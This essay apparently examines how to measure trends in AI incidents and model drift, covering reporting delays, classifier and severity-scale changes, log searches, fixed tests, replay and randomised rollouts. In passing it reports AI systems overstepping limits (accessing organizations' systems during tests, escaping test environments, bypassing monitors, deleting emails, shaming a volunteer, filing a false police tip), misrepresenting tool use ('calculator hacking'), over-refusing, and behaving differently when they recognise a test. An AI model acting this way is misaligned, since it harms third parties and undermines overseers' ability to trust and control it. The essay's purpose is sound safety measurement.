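Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported this on July 30 and dated the earliest incidents to April. The OECD incident monitor's entry on the case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated September 1. A chart based on entry dates would put these events in September, although they happened between April and July. On September 9, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the company had found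 in August in transcripts that its first scan had missed.

| Incident | Happened | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a fourth organization's systems | January | September 9 | 7 to 8 months |
| Access to three organizations' systems | April to July | July 30 | up to 4 months |
| Agents' posts on wikis | May 11 to July 2 | September 4 | 64 to 116 days |
| Visa applications | May and August | October 9 | 1 to 5 months |
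| False police tip | July 18 | October 9 | 83 days |

On August 31, only the second row was public. The other four all contain events from before that date.

The table can include only incidents that have already come to light, so its delays are not a representative sample. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were still investigating tens of thousands of cases. Each confirmed case would add to the count for the month in which it occurred, which analysts may already have charted. The effect on a trend would also depend on whether analysts count incidents or posts, since the wiki episode counts as one incident or about 18,000 posts.

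### When a disclosure rule changes the delay

A nowcast relies on new reports arriving as quickly as old ones did. Suppose a disclosure duty takes effect on July 1 in the reporting-triangle example and raises the share of events reported in the month they occur from 40% to 80%. The database then receives 138 reports of July events instead of 69. An analyst who still divides by 0.4 gets 345 events, twice the true number of 173, and could mistake faster reporting by companies for a sharp rise in how dangerous the model is.

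At the end of July, a count of 138 could mean either that events doubled or that reporting became faster, and the August reports are needed to tell which. If 345 events occurred in July and the old delays still apply, about 104 more of them will be reported in August. If reporting has sped up, at most 35 remain to be reported.

Re-estimating the delays from all the data can make the error worse. If the duty also covers older incidents, companies will in July report everything outstanding from April, May and June. The triangle then contains more reports with delays of one to three months, so the analyst concludes that reporting is slow. The estimated same-month share falls from 40% to 32%, and the nowcast for July rises to 427. The estimate for June becomes 218 instead of 144, although every June event is already in the database.

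Several developments in 2026 could change delays in this way. On October 9, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". Curi and colleagues note that the announcement did not specify penalties. Within days, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the task force assigned an official to design a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, including channels for reporting near misses. OpenAI had already promised, after the wiki episode, its own framework for disclosing misaligned behavior.

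Requiring companies to report events "immediately" may shorten delays less than the word suggests, because a company cannot report what it hasn't found. For the Philadelphia tip, disclosure on the day of discovery would have cut the delay from 83 days to 72. Rules can also slow reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what went wrong could help a plaintiff or prosecutor, which gives companies a reason to have lawyers review it first. If the share of events reported in the month they happened fell from 40% to 20%, a nowcast that still assumed the old delays would estimate 87 events for July, half the true number.

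Other proposals would change which incidents companies must report, as well as how quickly. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The brief recommends extending reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would add events that previously would not have been reported, and a correction for reporting delays cannot distinguish these from an increase in incidents.

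Abraham and colleagues recommend legal reporting deadlines of between 24 hours and 15 days, depending on severity. Adopting these deadlines would invalidate the fixed reporting delays in their model, and they leave delays that vary over time to future work. Delays have already changed for deepfake incidents, which often took years to reach the database if they occurred before 2019.

An analyst can handle a new rule by estimating delays separately for events before and after it takes effect. Until there are several months of data under the new rule, the nowcast should cover both possibilities, which in the example means 173 to 345 events for July. This requires a database that keeps the date of each event and the date it was first recorded. If the database also kept the dates when each event was discovered and when the authorities were notified, analysts could see which part of the delay a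 rule had shortened.

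## When detection itself changes

Correcting for reporting delays shows how many events will eventually be recorded, but not whether the same events would have been recorded if they had happened a year earlier. That depends on ascertainment, the process by which an event is noticed, classified and recorded. Ascertainment changes when a company installs a new classifier, revises its severity scale or searches its old logs, and when the public starts paying more attention.

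If harmful conversations are rare, even a tiny improvement in a classifier can change the measured trend. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it does not flag. In this example, the share of conversations that are harmful stays at 0.10%.

| Per million conversations | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
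| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 99.90% | 99.95% |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 999 | 500 |
| Flagged rate | 0.19% | 0.14% |

The improved classifier lowers the flagged rate by 26%, although nobody's behavior has changed. Only 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, so more than half of the old classifier's flags were false. If 10% of conversations were harmful, the same improvement would lower the flagged rate by only 0.5%.

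### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula for medical screening tests that recovers the true rate when both error rates are known:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the old classifier this is (0.19% − 0.10%) / (90% − 0.10%), or 0.10%, and the new classifier gives the same answer.

The correction is unstable when events are rare because it subtracts one small number from another of similar size. An analyst who keeps using the old classifier's specificity after the switch estimates a rate of 0.04%. This is a 56% fall, worse than the 26% fall without any correction. If the analyst assumes the old classifier's specificity is 99.80%, the estimated rate is negative.

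Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a lot of labeling. Among 1,000 harmless conversations, the old classifier should flag one on average, but it has a 37% chance of flagging none. The analyst would then assume perfect specificity and estimate a rate of 0.21%, twice the true one. Estimating the rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 475,000 harmless conversations, even if everything else were known exactly.

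Having reviewers read a sample of the flagged conversations takes fewer resources. They would find that 47% of the old classifier's flags and 64% of the new one's are correct, so each classifier correctly flags 0.09% of all conversations. As long as sensitivity stays constant, this figure gives the right trend even if the sensitivity is unknown. Checking sensitivity is harder, because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain only about one that is harmful. Reviewers can find more by reading mainly conversations that scored just below the threshold, and can then weight the results to represent all unflagged conversations.

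### Overlap samples

A company that replaces a classifier can run the old and new versions on the same stored conversations. In the example, the old version flags 1,899 of a million conversations and the new one flags 1,400. Because the conversations are the same, the difference must come from the classifiers. Reviewers then need to read only the conversations on which the two disagree. If the 500 that only the old classifier flagged are harmless, the new one is more accurate. If many are harmful, the new one is missing real events.

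Rescoring a stored sample from every earlier month with the new classifier avoids the error that comes from dividing all later figures by a fixed conversion factor. Such a factor, calculated from the overlap as 0.74 here, depends on how common harm is. If the true rate doubles, the new classifier flags 0.23%, which converts to 0.31%, while the old classifier would have flagged 0.28%.

If privacy rules require a company to delete old conversations, it can run the old and new classifiers side by side for a few weeks before switching. Even an unchanged classifier needs rechecking, because its error rates depend on what users write.

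### New severity scales

Changing a severity scale can make every category look better without changing any outcome. Feinstein, Sosin and Wells described this in 1985, after comparing lung cancer patients treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in 1977 in each of the three main stages. But newer scans had revealed small metastases that doctors would once have missed, so some patients moved from an early stage to a late one. These patients were sicker than the others in the early stage and healthier than the others in the late stage, so moving them raised survival in both. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms instead, the two cohorts had similar survival.

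They called this stage migration the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a comedian's joke that people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. Albertsen and colleagues measured the effect in 2005 by having a pathologist regrade old tissue samples from 1,858 men with prostate cancer. The average grade rose from 5.95 to 6.8, and the grade-adjusted death rate seemed to fall by 28%, although the men and their outcomes were the same.

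The same thing happens if an AI company broadens its definition of a severe incident. In this invented example, 20 of 100 incidents move from "minor" to "severe", and three of those 20 had harmed someone.

| | Incidents, old scale | Harmed someone | Incidents, new scale | Harmed someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 80 | 4 (5%) | 60 | 1 (2%) |
| Severe | 20 | 12 (60%) | 40 | 15 (38%) |
| All | 100 | 16 (16%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

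Incidents seem to have become less harmful in both categories, while the number graded severe has doubled. Regrading a sample of old incidents on the new scale would expose both errors.

### Public attention

News coverage can change records that depend on people coming forward, an effect that drug safety specialists call stimulated reporting. In 2007, the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet sold in New Zealand, changed the inactive ingredients but kept the active one. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie reported in 2009 that the country had received 14 reports of side effects from the drug in the previous 30 years. In the 18 months after the change, amid heavy media coverage, it received more than 1,400, which raised the reporting rate about 2,000-fold. Some patients may have felt real symptoms after switching, but the change in the tablets can't plausibly explain an increase of that size.

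Public counts of AI incidents have the same weakness. *Scheming in the wild*, a study of AI systems that covertly pursue aims their users did not set, depends on people posting evidence on the social network X. The researchers searched for posts that mentioned an AI system, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They found 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026. A fast, cheap language model narrowed these to 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the strength of the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9.

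Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. One case alone, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts. In the highest-scoring incident, which scored 8, an agent published a blog post shaming the volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to a widely used programming library.

The study used the same model and rubric throughout, so more lenient scoring cannot explain the 4.9-fold rise in monthly incidents. The total number of incidents, however, depends heavily on how strictly posts are scored. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum to count as an incident, so scoring every post one point lower would have left 182.

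A constant rate of false positives could not have produced the rise either. The researchers checked the scoring on 52 selected posts, and Opus 4.6 agreed with two experts' consensus slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other. A check that small cannot detect a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, about 31 of the 65 incidents in the first month and 53 of the 319 in the last would be false. Real incidents would then have risen almost eightfold, so the false positives would have made the increase look smaller than it was.

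### Does the comparison with other posts settle it?

The study's second measure of attention, posts combining AI with a negative reaction, rose 1.3-fold, compared with 1.7-fold for posts about scheming. If incidents had risen only because people were discussing AI's problems more, they should also have risen about 1.3-fold.

Neither measure counts the agents in use. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, and several new coding models came out during the study, and the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If the number of agents doubled over the whole period, the rise per agent would be about 2.5-fold. Also dividing by the 1.7-fold growth in posts would leave 1.4-fold, but this may correct twice for the same growth, since more users write more posts.

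The comparison also doesn't measure how willing people are to post about incidents they experience. If agents caused 10,000 such incidents in both months, an increase in the share posted from 0.65% to 3.2% would account for the entire rise. A viral case could raise that share by showing developers that screenshots of misbehaving agents attract attention. Merging duplicates removes repeated posts about the viral case, but not the posts it prompted about other incidents.

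Even so, the number of incidents probably did rise. More agents were working with access to files, passwords and live systems, so even an unchanged model would have had more chances to do damage. Some of the cases are also more than anecdotes. For example, the volunteer whom the agent had shamed published his own account. People may also have become less likely to post about incidents as deleted files stopped being news. The evidence for drift is much weaker, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme.

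### The July 2026 figures

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British think tank behind the study, now runs an incident count called the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes deception and misalignment as worsening.

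The increase looks less dramatic in the longer series. July's 306 incidents averaged 9.9 a day, compared with 5.3 in June and 10.0 in the last month of the original study. If the Observatory's methods have stayed the same, July mostly reversed a fall since the spring. An automatically generated news item, DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), reports a record 11.3 a day for the 30 days to August 7, only 13% above the level in February and March.

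OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21, so stimulated reporting is a plausible cause of at least part of the July increase. Daily counts would help test this, because a rise that began well before the disclosure would need another explanation.

### The reporting funnel

Before an incident appears in a public count, someone has to notice it, recognize it as significant and report it publicly, as Eastern Eye explains in its coverage of the Observatory. The people running the database then have to find the report and accept it. Suppose a million incidents occur. Users notice 10% of them, recognize 10% of those as significant and post about 1% of the ones they recognize, and the database picks up half of the posts. It then contains 50 incidents. If each of these four shares rises by a fifth, the count more than doubles to about 104, although no single change would attract much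 notice.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm separately from exposure, the opportunity for harm to occur. They call a problem "escalating" if harm per exposure is rising and exposure isn't falling, and "mitigating" if exposure is growing but harm per exposure isn't rising. A problem is "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure isn't, and "receding" if harm per exposure is falling and exposure isn't growing. They leave a problem unclassified if experts cannot narrow an estimate to within a factor of 100.

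Mengesha and colleagues' case study shows how badly raw counts can mislead. The AI Incident Database had two entries in 2024 and twelve in 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The estimated number of harms described in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, probably mostly because three of the 2025 entries were composites that each covered many cases. One of the three was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Their estimate of the actual number of harmful conversations rose only 1.7-fold.

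Trends are more reliable than levels when the detection bias stays constant over time, because a constant bias cancels out. A new company disclosure or a viral case changes the bias, so it no longer cancels out.

### Dividing incidents by use

In their insurance study, Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index, which averages public incidents, disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and lawsuits, rose 3.77-fold from 2023 to 2025. Their usage index, which combines the numbers of users, messages and tokens with business spending, rose 19.26-fold. Dividing the incident index by the usage index gives the fall of more than 80% mentioned earlier. Leaving out any single series still gives a fall of between 69% and 89%.

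Trout and colleagues list biases in almost every series. The last column of the table shows which way each bias would probably push the ratio.

| Series | Bias | Probable effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Public incidents | More public interest produces more reports | Raises it |
| Public incidents | Familiar kinds of failure get less coverage | Lowers it |
| Company disclosures | More spending on detection finds more violations | Raises it |
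| Lawsuits | Filings depend on the legal market as well as on harm | Unclear |
| Tokens | Reasoning models use far more tokens for small gains | Lowers it |
| Business spending | Spending is not adjusted for falling prices | Raises it |

For public incidents, they suspect that growing underreporting heavily outweighs the effect of greater interest, which weakens their conclusion that the rate improved. If the share of incidents reaching the index fell by 80% in two years, the true rate per unit of use would not have improved. A drop that large across all four series seems unlikely, but a smaller one would still make the improvement look larger than it was.

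The choice of denominator matters even more. Public incidents roughly doubled while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. The only comparison within one company covers OpenAI from 2024 to 2025. Its moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by 12%. Trout and colleagues think better detection may have masked a larger improvement at OpenAI.

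They also had to remove a one-time event from the data. In 2024, OpenAI withdrew a feature that let search engines find shared chats and deleted the links in bulk. Those deletions made up more than 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. Including them would have created a peak in 2024 and an apparent improvement in 2025.

A good denominator counts opportunities for the specific event. For agents that delete files without permission, that would be the number of sessions in which an agent could delete files. Companies have this figure, but outsiders generally don't.

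### Searches of old logs

Looking harder for something that was there all along can make it seem more common, as happened with thyroid cancer in South Korea. A national cancer screening program began in 1999, and many clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound for a small extra fee. In 2014, Ahn, Kim and Welch reported that the rate of diagnosis had risen 15-fold between 1993 and 2011, while deaths from the disease had hardly changed. Many adults have tiny thyroid cancers that never cause symptoms, and the scans were finding them. After a group of doctors campaigned against the scans in 2014, thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year.

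AI companies' logs can also contain many events that nobody has looked for. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents within a day of starting. The two affected organizations that it had managed to reach had not noticed anything, so without the search these incidents might never have been counted.

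After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The rate fell from 2.1 incidents per 100,000 transcripts searched in the first search to 0.0008 in the second because the second covered many kinds of transcript in which such an incident was unlikely. Comparing rates per transcript searched is therefore of little use unless the searches cover the same kinds of transcript.

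The second search is reassuring about incidents as serious as the four, but finding those four again is weak evidence that it would find others. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also designed the search knowing what the four looked like.

OpenAI began a similar review of "broader activity from our models" (quoted in CTech). The tens of thousands of cases that Mills reported include escapes from isolated test environments, hijacked websites and attempts to bypass monitors. The cases come from both internal tests and real use, and they include failed attempts as well as successful ones. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

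Some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehavior, so the number of incidents depends on how many tests a company runs. In one set of adversarial tests, where the task was impossible without leaving the test environment, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, the same model would make 1,500 attempts in 100,000 runs and 15,000 in a million. Combining such cases with incidents from ordinary use would make a company look more dangerous because it ran more tests.

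Searching old logs can make the incident count rise or fall suddenly even when the model's actual incident rate is constant. Suppose a model causes ten incidents every month, routine monitoring finds one of them, and the company keeps its logs for twelve months. A search then finds seven more incidents in each of those months. The count by month of discovery jumps from 1 to 85 and drops back to 1. The count by month of occurrence rises from 1 to 8 where the surviving logs begin and falls back to 1 after the last month searched.

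To avoid this, a company can record how it discovered each incident and base its trend only on those that routine monitoring found. It can also repeat the same search at regular intervals on logs of the same kind and completeness. Changes in reporting policy need to be accounted for too. The disclosure framework that OpenAI promised after the wiki episode is to cover training and evaluation as well as deployment, according to Fortune (2026). Incidents from training and evaluation should be counted separately, since adding them to deployment incidents would make the deployed models seem to have become worse.

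## Testing the model apart from its users

Researchers can isolate a model from its users by choosing its inputs themselves. The simplest way is to repeat the same prompts over time. If the settings and scoring also stay the same, a change in the results beyond random variation must come from the model or the system that serves it.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The best-known fixed test compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) first asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many users took this as proof that the model had deteriorated.

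All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". The original result therefore reflected a changed default answer rather than a lost skill. They distinguish a model's capability from its behavior, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt, and argue that only the behavior had changed.

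In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers and reported each kind of error separately. For GPT-4, their figures give:

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes identified correctly | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites identified correctly | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Average length of reply, in characters | 638 | 4 |

Even the 84% is weak evidence of skill. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% without testing any divisor except 2 and 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factors below 30, which probably explains why the March version did so much worse on them.

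The prompt asked the model to think step by step, and the June version had stopped doing so. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a much smaller gap than with it. The change in behavior still counts as drift because the same prompt produced different behavior, whether or not the model lost any ability.

The dispute also covered code. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June version's programs passed the tests, up from 52% for the earlier version.

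Safety tests can be one-sided in the same way. The paper also tested GPT-4 on 100 sensitive questions that it should have declined, and the share it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this test. GPT-4's response rate on harmless opinion surveys also fell, from 97.6% to 22.1%, so part of the apparent gain in safety may have been a general increase in refusals. Adding harmless questions that merely sound sensitive would help distinguish safer behavior from a general increase in refusals.

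### How much an unchanged model varies

A fixed test can detect drift only if the change is larger than the model's ordinary variation from run to run. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts 20 or 30 times to gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI serves, and to a Llama model on a local machine. At temperature 0, which should remove randomness from the choice of words, the number of distinct replies was 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for Llama. At temperature 0.7, it was 99% for both.

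The 24% means that 30 runs produced about seven distinct replies, not that the output differed roughly a quarter of the time, as Nicholson interprets it. One of those replies could account for most of the runs. A perfectly repeatable model would still score 3%, because it would produce one distinct reply in 30 runs. The measure also counts any change of wording as a different reply, even if the meaning is the same.

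Measuring how often answers change is more useful for studying drift. Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of the answers changed between March and June. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of that change.

Kaplan built this kind of check into an instrument for measuring drift in a model's disposition. One part asks 30 questions, each in six wordings, to test whether a model declines resources or influence beyond what its task needs. In the null test, 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance alone.

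Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time. For the self-interest questions, it was about 3 points for a small reasoning model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. For a set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the tested models, not from the AI classifier that scored them, so adding questions would help more than improving the classifier.

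Two other results limit what such a test can show. The same unmodified model's scores differed by up to 3 points between server instances, so a null test on a single server understates the noise in a monitoring program that runs for months. After training in which 75% of the medical advice was harmful, the reasoning model's self-interest score fell by 30 points with reasoning switched off, but by only 1 point, which was within the noise, with reasoning switched on. A company that tests only with reasoning on would miss a change that affects every customer who turns it off to save money.

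Detecting changes in rare behaviors requires far larger tests. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Six wordings of the same question do not count as six independent tests, because a model tends to answer them alike.

### Returning to the same model name

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another AI model played the user in 20-turn conversations, starting from 14 opening prompts. They compared their October 2025 results for the API name gpt-5-chat-latest with mid-August results from an existing benchmark that used the same prompts. In August, harmful behaviors such as reinforcing delusions were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as urging the user to seek help, but in October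 the helpful behaviors were more common by a similar factor.

GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two dates, so a general change in the simulated user or the scoring is unlikely to explain the reversal. The size of the reversal is uncertain because each reply influences the rest of its conversation and there were only 14 conversations. The change itself is less surprising because OpenAI can point a model name ending in "latest" to a new version.

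GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in ChatGPT's chat interface, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. Kirgis and colleagues assume that the underlying model was the same and that additional instructions or filters caused the difference. A fixed test through the API could therefore miss a change in ChatGPT's safeguards.

A dated model name should be more stable. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and again a year later with identical prompts. The model had to choose how much to invest in a startup, given a fixed pitch and one of 216 founder profiles that differed only in name, pronouns and university. Each profile ran 25 times, for 5,400 calls.

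Founders from elite universities received more money both times, but their advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Tested jointly, nine effects of gender, origin and university changed significantly (p = 0.005). No individual change remained significant after correction for multiple testing when Facchini treated the 36 founder names, rather than the individual calls, as the independent units. The results suggest that some of the effects changed but don't reliably identify which ones.

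Facchini repeated the test five weeks later to measure the noise, and the elite advantage was 0.38. The change over the year was about ten times the change over those five weeks. But a single repeat gives a weak estimate of noise, and another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-sol, fell from 0.34 to 0.17 over the same five weeks. The 2025 records also lack the model name returned by the server.

The other three models from the 2025 audit could not be retested in the same way because their providers had retired two of them and withdrawn the third from the service used for the audit. The replacements also favored elite founders, though sometimes in a different way. DeepSeek's old model mostly gave them larger amounts, while its successor mostly funded them more often, so the gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice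 of changes, but New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, so an audit can outlast the model it describes.

Cheaper tests can indicate when a full audit is due. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that its hourly checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. These checks track word probabilities, which many providers hide. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the words. It searches for prompts on which two possible next words are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change in the model alters how often each appears. The paper demonstrates the method on 131 endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one set of ordinary prompts for every model, which avoids a new search after each change. These methods can detect that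 a model has changed, but not whether it has become more harmful.

### Replaying stored prompts

Fixed tests become less representative as people's requests change, and the WildChat study found that prompts can shift considerably within a year. Replay solves this by taking prompts from real use. A company stores a sample of prompts from two periods, runs both samples through the old and new models, and scores all the replies with the same classifier.

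With the coding and personal conversations from the earlier example, the shares of flagged replies are:

| | Old prompts | New prompts | Prompt effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.25% | 2.0% | +0.75 |
| New model | 0.94% | 1.5% | +0.56 |
| Model effect (points) | −0.31 | −0.50 | |

Usage records cover only the old model on old prompts and the new model on new prompts, so they show a rise from 1.25% to 1.5%. Each column of the table compares the two models on identical prompts, and in both columns the new model has a quarter fewer flags. Each row shows how the change in prompts affected one model's flag rate. The average model effect is −0.41 points and the average prompt effect is +0.66 points, the same as in the Kitagawa decomposition.

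Unlike that decomposition, replay doesn't require sorting prompts by topic. If people asking about relationships are more distressed than a year ago, their stored prompts reflect this, and both models receive the same prompts. But the company must keep the old model running and have permission to reuse the prompts. It also needs about 17,000 replies from each model to detect the 0.31-point improvement 80% of the time, if the two sets of replies are independent. Using the same prompts for both models usually lowers that number somewhat.

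OpenAI uses replay to predict how a new model will behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, generated the next reply with the new model, and compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior with those later found in live use. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

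Replay was most useful when behavior changed substantially. In the 13 cases where the rate of some prohibited content changed at least 1.5-fold, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12, while a test made of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, replay's estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in only 11 of the 20 categories.

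The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own live conversations through GPT-5.4. The replayed and live rates still differed, so the replay system did not match the live one. They isolated the effect of the prompts by comparing GPT-5.4's results on its own conversations with its results on its predecessor's. The change in prompts altered the rate of any category by a factor of at most about 2.5. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay system and the live product, including the tools the model could use.

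### Why replay works for only one reply

Replay gives the new model a stored conversation up to a user's latest message and samples its reply. This matches the definition of drift because the input and the context are both fixed. Replay becomes unreliable if the analyst continues to the user's next stored message, because that message responds to the old model's reply. For example, "yes, do the second one" makes no sense if the new model offered only one option.

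Even without such mismatches, replies late in a stored conversation can give the wrong live rate. The rate of harmful replies at turn t is

rate(t) = Σ over histories h of (how often h occurs at turn t) × (chance of a harmful reply after h).

Replay tests the new model's replies, but on conversation histories produced with the old model. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) makes the same distinction for training on logged conversations, which ignores how the new model's replies would change later turns.

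Suppose a chatbot's second reply has a 20% chance of being harmful if its first reply endorsed a user's delusion and a 1% chance otherwise. The old model endorses the delusion in 30% of conversations and the new one in 10%, but both respond the same way to any given history. In live use, the second reply is harmful in 6.7% of the old model's conversations and 2.9% of the new model's. When an analyst replays the old model's histories through the new model, the rate is 6.7%, so the analyst sees no improvement at that turn.

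Several experiments confirm that earlier replies in a conversation affect later ones. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) varied the conversation before a fixed question and found that a Llama model tended to repeat earlier refusals and sycophancy, but repeated earlier factual errors much less often. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), one model took over a conversation from another and sometimes relied on the first model's answers instead of the text under discussion. Switching between versions of GPT-5 had almost no effect, so replaying one model's conversations with another may be safer when the two are closely related. Earlier replies can also make a model look better than it is, because, as *CONFETTI* (2025) points out, a history of correct replies gives it good examples to imitate.

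The effect does not always occur. Before each question, Kaplan placed 100 exchanges in which the model appeared to have given harmful medical advice. The model's self-interest score stayed within 1 point of its score after exchanges with correct advice, although the model ran out of its word budget before answering more often than it did after correct advice.

A simulated user can respond to whatever the new model writes. Using simulated users, *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) found that models that resisted a harmful request made all at once complied much more when the user spread it over several turns. But simulated users may not act like real ones, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate theirs against real conversations. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the predictions.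 This result is somewhat reassuring about average rates, but less so about harms that build up over a long conversation.

### Randomly assigning users to versions

A company can measure the effect of a new model on whole conversations by randomly assigning live accounts to the old or new version during the same weeks. Both groups then contain similar users and experience the same news and seasons, and their conversations go through the same classifier. Assigning accounts is better than assigning single conversations, because a user whom one version refuses might otherwise take the request to the other.

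Random assignment measures the effect of releasing a model, including any change in what users ask it, while replay compares models' replies to the same prompts. Suppose the share of personal conversations doubled because of an advertising campaign. Both groups then have the new mix of prompts, and the flagged rates are 2.0% for the old version and 1.5% for the new one. But if the share doubled because the new model is warmer and invites more personal conversations, only its own users change. The rates are then 1.25% for the old version and 1.5% for the new one, so releasing the new model has raised the rate of harm. The replay table is the same in both cases, because the new model gives safer replies to any given prompt.

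The company can keep a small group on the old version for several months after the release to see whether the difference lasts. The analysis should include everyone assigned to either version, even those who stopped using the product. Detecting a difference between 2.0% and 1.5% takes about 11,000 independent conversations per version. If each account contributes ten conversations whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the number rises to about 20,000. For severe harms, a company may be unwilling to expose users to a version it suspects is worse, so it has to use replay first.

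### Tests that models recognize

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labeled 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The conventional tests often had obvious signs of being tests, such as the format of an exam question.

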